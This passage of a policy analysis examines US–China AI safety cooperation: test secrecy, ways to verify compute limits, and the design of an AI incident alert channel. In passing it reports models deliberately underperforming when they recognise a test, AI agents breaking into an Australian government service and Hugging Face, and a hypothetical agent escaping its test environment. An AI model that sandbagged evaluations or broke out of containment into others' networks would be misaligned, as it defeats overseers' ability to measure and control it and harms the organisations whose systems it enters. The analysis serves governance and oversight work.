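| What the American discloses | What a Chinese official might learn |
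|---|---|
| The ability that worries the United States | Which attacks American models can already carry out, or American defenders can't yet stop |
| The tasks in the test | Which systems and methods American agencies consider important |
| The threshold | How capable a model must be to get past American defences |
| A model's score | How far ahead the United States is |

A second reason to keep such a test secret is that developers who know the questions can train a model to do well or, if a high score would bring restrictions, to do badly. A test that both governments had seen might therefore be less informative than one that either kept to itself.

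Chinese officials face similar risks. An admission that a Chinese model could help criminals break into networks would support the case for banning Chinese models in the United States, which the administration was reportedly considering in July. American agencies might also learn from it what Chinese models could do for the Chinese state. A denial might not be credible, because UK AISI and CAISI had found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks.

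A public test would avoid some of this. The 41 browser flaws come from ExploitBench, a public benchmark that Carnegie Mellon University developed. The two governments could use a test like it to define a dangerous score without discussing any secret target. They would give away little, since CAISI has already published how American models did on ExploitBench. But they would have to replace the flaws regularly to keep developers from training on them, and a model that did poorly on browsers might still be dangerous to a power grid.

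### What can rivals safely share?

MacCarthy and Schonander propose an exchange without bargaining, which would avoid much of the problem. They compare it to the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, for which the two governments had to negotiate only the timing and context of the announcement. Testers could likewise explain how they attack their own models to find weaknesses, without asking for anything in return.

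Sharing some safety methods could even benefit the country that shares them. Criminals anywhere can download K3 and use it against American companies, so the United States would benefit if Moonshot learned to build safeguards that are harder to remove. China would also benefit if American companies became better at keeping hackers from misusing their models.

Not all safety methods are harmless to share, so officials would have to judge each one separately. MacCarthy and Schonander want the two sides to discuss false answers and defective code, which can cause serious accidents in critical infrastructure. A company that learned how to prevent those problems would have a safer product that was also more competitive. A method of detecting dangerous requests would do much less to help a rival catch up, though an attacker who knew exactly how it worked might find a way around it.

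Refusing to talk would also leave each government knowing less about the other. In talks, American officials could find out which dangers Chinese testers take seriously and what those testers can measure. Chinese officials could ask whether American companies really expect a decisive lead. They might not believe the answer, but at present each side has to guess how much the other thinks it would gain by racing.

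## Could either side check that the other was complying?

Neither government could reliably check today whether the other was keeping to a limit on AI development. Some narrower promises would already be easy to check, and several research groups think a few years of serious work could make limits on large data centres checkable too. Arms control experts use the term "verification" for gathering evidence that a party is keeping an agreement, rather than relying on its word.

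How hard it is to verify compliance depends on what was promised. If both governments promised that no company would train a model with more than a set amount of computation, each would have to find out what every large data centre in the other country had been doing and be confident that it hadn't missed any. If they promised to test models before release, each would need to know that the tests were honest and that the company released the same model it had tested. To verify a ban on using AI to attack power grids, each would need evidence of what people had asked a model to do, perhaps in one conversation among billions. If they agreed to report accidents, each would have to find the accidents that nobody reported.

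### Why count chips?

American and Soviet negotiators could limit missiles partly because missiles are large, come from factories and can't be copied. A trained AI model is a file that someone can copy in hours. The copy works as well as the original, and inspecting the original doesn't reveal whether a copy exists. Training data and algorithms are just as easy to move.

Chips are much harder to hide. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, recommends building verification around chips because they are physical objects. Frontier developers also need buildings, electricity and cooling to run the chips. Few companies can make the best ones. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three firms make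 the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the processors' finest circuits.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the problem into four questions:

- Did the company really use its chips as it declared?
- Did that declared use follow the rules?
- Did the company also use its known data centres for something it didn't declare?
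- Does it have data centres that it didn't declare at all?

A government that wants to cheat has to get past only one of these checks, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check. If inspectors have a 90 percent chance of catching a false declaration but only a 30 percent chance of finding a secret data centre, the government will build the secret data centre. A 30 percent chance of being caught is too low to deter cheating even in the mildest version of the game described earlier, where deterrence required a one-in-three chance.

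### What could each method show?

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten methods by the access they need. Some need little or no help from the country under suspicion, some need its permission, and some depend on special rules for hardware.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Access needed | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and intelligence | Where large data centres are | Small sites, and usually what the chips are doing | None | In use |
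| Chip records | Who owns how many chips | Smuggled and untraced chips | Records of makers and buyers | Partial records exist |
| Site inspection | Whether a site matches its declaration | What the software does | Entry to data centres | Familiar from nuclear inspections |
| Monitoring of computing work | Whether chips ran what the company declared | Undeclared sites | Devices in or beside the chips | Prototypes |
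| Tests of models | What a model can do | Models that nobody hands over | The model, or a secure place to run it | Routine at home, not between rivals |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Breaches that staff know about | Small, loyal teams | Safe contact with staff | Could start soon, with uncertain results |

Satellites detect large data centres more reliably than small ones. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Smaller sites use the same kinds of cooling equipment as hospitals and hotels. Koopmanschap and Barten describe software that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in a set of satellite images but missed all four below it. They think outsiders could not rule out that a government had hidden a data centre with the computing power of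 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Huawei's Horinger site, at an estimated 81,000, falls within that range.

Each side could also check the other's compliance by tracking AI chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would still leave around a million unexplained. An international register could follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre, and inspectors could check a random sample. However, the people running the register would need access to Chinese chip factories as well as Taiwanese ones, because Chinese companies now make a large share of the AI chips sold in China. Beijing would also have to trust records from suppliers that already enforce American export controls.

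Inspectors who visit a site can count the chips, look for signs of tampering and install sealed cameras. Nuclear inspectors also compare a building with its plans during construction to check for hidden rooms. But a rack of chips looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or recommending videos, so inspectors also need evidence of what the chips are computing.

One of the three ways they could get that evidence is for the chip to keep a signed record of what it ran, which would give the fullest picture. But Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current AI chips are robust, and report that lone researchers with small budgets have broken similar ones. If the chips had to be replaced, four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Both sides would also have to trust the chips, but Beijing already worries about hidden backdoors in American ones, and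 Washington would presumably worry about Huawei's.

A second approach is to attach a separate device that records a random sample of the data passing between chips. The company declares which program and data it used, a secure computer reruns part of the work, and inspectors compare the results with the recording. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a design for such a device but leaves the search for undeclared chips to other methods.

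The third approach measures physical signs such as electricity use. If the chips in a data centre drew enough power for 100 units of work and the company declared 70, inspectors would ask about the other 30. Patterns in electricity use can also reveal the type of work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites 95 percent accuracy in recognising AI training across ten kinds of model, but only when nobody was trying to disguise it. This research is still small in scale. The measurements for *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) came from one H200 chip, while a real agreement could cover millions of chips.

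To check a promise about testing, inspectors have to know they are looking at the right model. A company can run its model file through a formula that produces a short code. The same file always gives the same code, and any change to the file gives a different one. The company hands over the code first and the model later, and inspectors check that the two match. Harack and colleagues propose running the tests in a neutral data centre that both countries would help build and secure. Neither country could copy the model, and only the results would leave the building.

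That data centre doesn't exist yet, but Britain's AI Security Institute has already run a pilot of confidential tests with Anthropic, according to Baker and colleagues. Even a secure test could mislead, because some models may deliberately do badly when they recognise a test.

The last group of methods relies on people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to an early version of Gemini, so a secret training project would probably have many witnesses. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, as well as rewards for reporting a breach. These arrangements need little new technology. But a Chinese engineer who told American officials about a secret project would risk prosecution for spying, and an American who reported one to Chinese officials might too. Both governments would have to protect such reports by law. These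 methods will also weaken as AI does more of the research and fewer people know what a company is training.

### How long would a computing limit last?

Many proposals would limit the number of calculations, or operations, that a company may use to train a model. Such limits are appealing because inspectors can estimate operations from the number of chips and how long they ran. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year.

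If training a model with a dangerous ability requires 10^26 operations today, it would require 10^26 ÷ 6^*t* after *t* years. The table also shows how long the training would take, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's maximum.

| When | Operations needed | Time with 10,000 chips | Time with 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 290 days | 8 years |
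| After one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 48 days | 16 months |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 8 days | 80 days |

A limit of 10^26 operations would prevent the ability from spreading today, but within two years a company could develop the ability with less than 3 percent of the computation allowed. It could do this at a site with 1,000 chips, which is probably too small for satellites to identify. The governments could lower the limit each year, but they would then have to monitor many more companies and universities.

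The real decline could be faster or slower. Ho and colleagues' figure is an average, and efficiency may improve at a different rate for biology or hacking than for the abilities in their data. A secret project might also lack the newest methods, because companies increasingly keep those to themselves.

Existing proposals for limiting AI training already look out of date. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which set a ceiling on training. Two set it at 10^27, which would not have stopped most of those Claude models, although both would require licences from 10^25. The pseudonymous commenter backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called Kaplan's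 figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more.

The strictest of the eight proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes capping training runs at 10^24 operations and monitoring those of 10^22 or more. MIRI would also restrict some AI research, which would slow gains in efficiency. But a ban on research would be even harder to check than a ban on training, because a few people can develop an algorithm with little equipment.

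Another option is to limit a measure of the model itself. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A more efficient algorithm lowers the loss, so this limit would not become outdated in the same way. But pretraining loss does not cover the second stage, when models learn much of their skill at coding and science. Kaplan values loss as a research tool but thinks a complete system of limits would have to compensate for its drawbacks. Checking loss would also be more intrusive than counting operations, since inspectors would have to test the model or trust the company's figure.

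Small measurement errors matter too. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes verifying a slowdown by having companies account for how they use all their computing power. It estimates that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If a company with 500,000 H100s could hide that share of its work, it would have 30,000 chips to spare, enough to perform about 9 × 10^25 operations in three months. A 6 percent error might be acceptable in an agreement to slow research, but not in a ban on any single training run of 10^26 operations.

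Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit can last forever. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models, so that governments can prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap. A limit that held for two years could still be worth having if governments used the time to repair software and strengthen controls on dangerous biological materials.

### What about models that anyone can download?

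Some Chinese promises are easy to check because people can download most leading Chinese models. American officials can run such a model and compare the results with the developer's report, as British and American testers did with Kimi K3's hacking skills. China can't do the same with the best American models, which stay on their developers' servers. Chinese testers might be able to question a model through its public service, but the company could recognise them and change the answers, and the testers would learn nothing about unreleased models.

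A promise not to publish models above a certain level of ability would also be fairly easy to check, because anyone can see a published model. The developer might claim the model was stolen, so the governments would need a way to investigate leaks. But this limit would mostly affect Chinese companies.

Limits on how people use a published model are nearly impossible to check, because anyone can keep a copy and run it on a few chips. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that uses thousands of chips over several months, and they acknowledge that a frontier model might be dangerous at a smaller scale. Any check would have to come before publication, as with the biological test described earlier.

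### Impossible, or a matter of engineering?

McGuire writes that any AI safety agreement with China "would be impossible to verify". Harack and colleagues largely agree that rules on what data centres compute can't be verified today, but they expect that five years of serious effort would change this. They expect this even though they assume that algorithms will improve quickly and that companies will be able to train large models across many small sites.

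They estimate that engineers might design and install separate monitoring devices in as little as several months, but that new security features inside chips would take several years to spread. Baker and colleagues give no date. They found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that cheaters could get around the hardware methods until researchers make substantial progress. Harack and colleagues are less hopeful about AI in weapons, where they think verification would remain limited even after five years.

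McGuire's "any agreement" goes too far, since outsiders could easily notice a missing test report or a forbidden download. His claim is stronger for limits on training, the agreements he cares about most. MIRI's plan does include a crude way to enforce those limits before better devices are ready. Companies would move their chips into monitored buildings, and inspectors would make sure that any chips whose work they could not check stayed switched off. It is much easier to confirm that a chip is off than to work out what it is computing. But the cost would be enormous, and neither government has shown any interest in accepting it.

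Verification can reasonably be called an engineering problem when both sides know where the data centres are. Amodo, a hardware company with a stake in the field, describes two early projects in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo itself is building a system that reruns declared work on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring equipment and publishes its results, including the failures. McGuire's position would be much weaker if such teams repeatedly failed to hide a large training run, but Harack and colleagues' forecast would look too optimistic if they kept succeeding after several years of improvements.

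Better monitoring devices would do little to find a secret data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten consider finding such sites the part of verification most likely to fail as the computing needed for a dangerous model shrinks. That job falls mainly to intelligence agencies, and outsiders can't judge how good they are at it. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, so their more hopeful findings about known chips don't settle the political problem.

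Secrecy could delay even a verification system that worked. In October 2026 Anthropic let METR, which evaluates AI models, examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. An international inspector could work the same way, but both governments would have to trust the inspector, whereas Anthropic had volunteered for its review. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could reduce the need for this trust by checking compliance without exposing secrets.

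Many people who build frontier models want governments to develop verification tools. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI's Sam Altman had discussed the idea with the White House, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). But the results the United States and China published after their September and November summits mention no joint work on verification.

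The two countries could start such work without agreeing on a limit. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of checking a treaty that neither country had yet ratified. American and Chinese engineers could run a similar experiment with a few racks of ordinary chips and a harmless model. Each side would take a turn hiding a training run while the other looked for it.

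## What would an AI incident channel need in order to work?

The incident channel is the most concrete result of the 2026 talks, and it requires little of either government because it involves no inspections or restrictions on companies. But to work in an emergency, it would need a shared definition of an incident and officials on duty at both ends. Neither government has announced such a definition or any staffing arrangements.

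### What have the two governments agreed?

In September each government published one sentence promising "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The two sentences, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints together, use different names for AI but otherwise make the same promise. Both omit the national security condition from Bessent's New York proposal, so the two governments either agreed to a broader channel or put off deciding its scope.

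Bessent has since given some idea of the channel's purpose. He told Axios that his talks with He Lifeng had covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state actors' use of AI for cyber or biological threats (*U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, Brown, 2026). He also said he still planned to propose a notification process, although Axios published the interview a week after both governments had announced the channel. The interview may predate the announcement, or he may have meant the procedure for using the channel.

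On 10 November, Bessent described a direct channel through which either country could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) noted that he gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert. EconoTimes reported that a week later there was still no public rule on what the recipient should do.

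Xinhua's account of the speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), covers the dialogue but not the channel. The omission may mean little, because the report is a short one on a gala dinner and China had already listed the channel among September's results. Bessent still spoke of the channel as something to set up, so presumably nobody had used it to send an alert by then.

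Bessent's phrase "its models" puts the duty to warn on the country whose model caused the incident. That makes sense if that country finds out first, but it works poorly for models that anyone can download. Bessent told Axios that Chinese models "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones, without guardrails, could go anywhere in the world. If a criminal in a third country alters one and uses it to attack an American bank, Beijing may not know about the attack and may not regard the altered copy as a Chinese model.

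### Would anyone have reported the incidents of 2026?

Several AI agents got into other organisations' systems in 2026. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI's models also hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, Roytburg reports. Neither account gives the date any government learned of the intrusion it describes.

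The US government would have had little reason to tell China about the Australian case. An alert would not have helped Chinese defenders, and it would have revealed something to Chinese officials about what an unreleased American model could do. The reason to alert China was stronger in the Hugging Face case, because Chinese developers publish their models there and an intruder who could alter those files might harm those developers and their users. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, also told the UN Security Council that his team used an open Chinese model to respond to the attack after safeguards on closed American models blocked it from using those.

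An incident that reached a Chinese network would be a better test. Suppose an American developer's agent escapes during testing and enters the computers of a Chinese logistics company.

| When | What happens | Who knows | What an American alert would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday morning | The agent leaves the test environment | Perhaps nobody | Nothing, because nobody can send one |
| Monday evening | The developer notices and shuts it down | The developer | That the developer's containment failed |
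| Tuesday | The Chinese company finds traces of an intruder from American servers | The company and Chinese regulators | Still only the failed containment |
| Thursday | The developer traces the agent to the Chinese network and tells US officials | Both governments, each with half the story | How capable the model is, and perhaps which software flaw it used |

In this scenario Beijing knows about the intrusion two days before Washington does. That is plausible because Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious network incidents within an hour. On Tuesday a Chinese official would see a skilled intrusion from American servers and have no reason to think it was an accident. The channel would be most useful then, but Washington, which is supposed to send the alert, wouldn't yet know there was anything to report. So the channel has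 to carry questions as well as warnings. China should be able to ask whether the intruder is an American model, and the United States should be able to reply that it is checking.

Washington would probably send the alert on Thursday if it thought China had already noticed the intrusion, because an explanation could prevent retaliation. If the agent had left no obvious traces, Washington would be tempted to stay silent, because an alert would embarrass an American company, invite questions about an unreleased model, and point Chinese hackers to a flaw that American networks might share. Yet an alert about an intrusion that China had missed would be the best evidence that the channel was worth having.

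China would face similar temptations if a Chinese agent entered an American hospital, and it would also fear that Washington would use the report to justify banning Chinese models. Bessent told Axios about a related case in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, an American company. Although the model was Chinese, Anthropic may well have known about the transfer before the Chinese government did.

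To add anything, an official alert must also arrive before news reports and company statements or contain more than they do. OpenAI has described the Australian incident publicly, so Chinese officials could read about it without Washington's help.

### What would the rules have to settle?

The first thing to settle is the threshold. If it is too low, officials will send so many alerts that nobody reads them, and if it is too high, the channel will stay silent. The World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks offer a useful model. They ask a government four questions, such as whether an outbreak is unexpected and whether it could spread abroad, and require a report if the answer to any two is yes. A version for AI might ask:

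- Did the system act outside its operator's instructions?
- Did it enter a network belonging to someone else?
- Is any copy still running beyond the operator's control?
- Could the other government mistake its actions for an attack?

The Australian case would probably have met the first two conditions, so a rule requiring an alert when any two are met would have produced one of no use to China. Requiring any three would exclude that case but still cover the agent in the Chinese logistics company. No such rule would cover deliberate hacking by either government, since neither would report its own spying.

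The analyst Paul Triolo has gone further and proposed a crisis mechanism in which the two governments would define red lines for AI in cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander think this exceeds what the next round of talks can achieve, and suggest only a commitment to get in touch between meetings when something urgent happens. A threshold for alerts falls between the two proposals, because it requires officials to agree on what they would report but doesn't forbid anything.

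Someone must also have authority to send an alert. If Bessent or He Lifeng had to approve each one, the first message could take days, partly because their offices aren't staffed overnight. The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this problem in 1987 by agreeing to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, where duty officers exchanged notices in standard formats at all hours. For AI, a duty officer could send a brief first notice within a few hours, and senior officials could decide later how much to add. The officer would also need a connection to the military crisis line that the two countries are negotiating separately, because an AI agent in a military network would concern both channels.

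A first notice could be useful without revealing much. It might give the time the incident began, the networks the agent may have reached, whether anyone has stopped it, and the name of someone to contact. The developer wouldn't have to explain how the agent escaped or how it scores on tests. The software flaw would be the hardest item to share, because Chinese defenders would need to know about it to repair their systems, while American officials would want to repair their own first.

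Both countries already belong to a 1986 convention that imposes a similar duty for nuclear accidents. It requires prompt notice of accidents whose radiation could cross a border, and lists the information a notice should contain. Governments agreed on it after the Soviet Union kept quiet about the Chernobyl disaster for nearly three days that year, until Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. However, radiation is easier to define than an AI incident, and other countries can detect it themselves.

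The recipient has to know that an alert is genuine. AI can now imitate an official's voice, and a forged alert could cause a crisis or distract defenders from a real attack. The Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 was well designed for this. It carried written messages, each side wrote in its own language, and operators tested the link every hour. An AI channel would also need codes exchanged in advance and equipment separate from ordinary government networks, because the agent might have entered those networks.

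Authentication proves who sent a message but not that it is true. Chinese officials would know that a government whose spies had left traces in a Chinese network could blame a runaway AI agent. To be believed, an American alert would have to include details that China could check, such as the addresses the agent used and the times it was active. If those matched the Chinese company's records, the alert would be more credible, though a careful spy agency could also supply accurate times.

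Finally, the two sides would have to agree on how the recipient of an alert responds. At a minimum, it should acknowledge the message within a fixed time and say whether it has seen the same activity. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. Each government could also promise not to treat an alert as an admission of guilt or use it to punish the company. That promise would be hard to enforce, but it would make officials more willing to send the first alert.

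### Why did China leave earlier calls unanswered?

The United States and China have had a direct line between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. Neither has been reliable in a crisis. After American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, Jiang Zemin would not speak to Bill Clinton for about a week. On 1 April 2001 a US Navy surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, the American plane made an emergency landing on the island, and American diplomats spent hours trying to find a senior Chinese official who would take their calls.

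In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, and the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in Biden's White House, had complained in 2021 that the few times Americans had used a hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

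The two best-known cases probably had different causes. In 2001 Chinese officials may not have known what they were allowed to say until their leaders had agreed on a position. In 2023 China openly declined to talk, as a way of showing anger. Better equipment would not have helped in either case. Duty officers with standing permission to acknowledge a message might have helped in 2001, unless their leaders had told them not to reply.

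China also objects to the purpose of such lines. American ships and aircraft regularly operate near China, while Chinese forces rarely operate near the American mainland. In the Chinese view, a line that makes accidents less dangerous lets the Americans continue these operations with less fear. Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, told a conference in Singapore in June 2023 that the best way to prevent accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away.

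The same argument could apply to AI. If American companies test powerful agents and Washington can phone Beijing whenever one escapes, China bears some of the danger of a race it isn't leading. But a phone line between governments seems unlikely to make a company run riskier tests. The objection is stronger for military hackers, who might take more chances in Chinese networks if they could explain a mistake afterwards. Chinese models that anyone can download also create risks for the United States, so the danger is more mutual than it is at sea.

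China accepted the AI channel, whatever doubts it had. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the summit's crisis-management mechanisms as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

Military contacts have sometimes worked. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. In September 2024, China told the United States in advance that it would fire a long-range missile into the Pacific. In both cases, one side had information to give and the other had good reason to listen. Austin's call in 2023 was more demanding for China because it required a minister to hold a conversation during a dispute. A written AI alert could serve much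 of its purpose even if nobody in Beijing wanted to talk.

### How could outsiders tell whether the channel works?

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to the UN Security Council that governments begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify them, and only then set up a global alert system, Roytburg reports. The United States and China have started with the alerts. This is easier, but without verification neither country can tell whether the other's silence means that nothing has happened.

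The public would see some signs of a working channel even if its messages stayed secret. Each government would name the office that runs its end, and both would announce that they had tested the line. They could practise on incidents that companies have already disclosed, which would expose no new secrets. For each incident, they would write the alert that one government should have sent and the reply it should have received. Announcing such an exercise would be better evidence that the channel works than another leaders' statement in Miami.

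The best evidence that the channel worked would be one government using it to warn the other about an embarrassing incident it would rather have kept quiet, before the incident was in the news. A channel used only for good news or complaints about the other side's models would be mostly symbolic. A long period without alerts would be harder to interpret, since there might have been no serious incidents to report.

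The channel would also have to stay open during disputes over other issues. If China suspended it, as it has suspended other talks, the two countries would lose contact when a stray AI agent in a power company's network is most likely to be mistaken for the start of a war.
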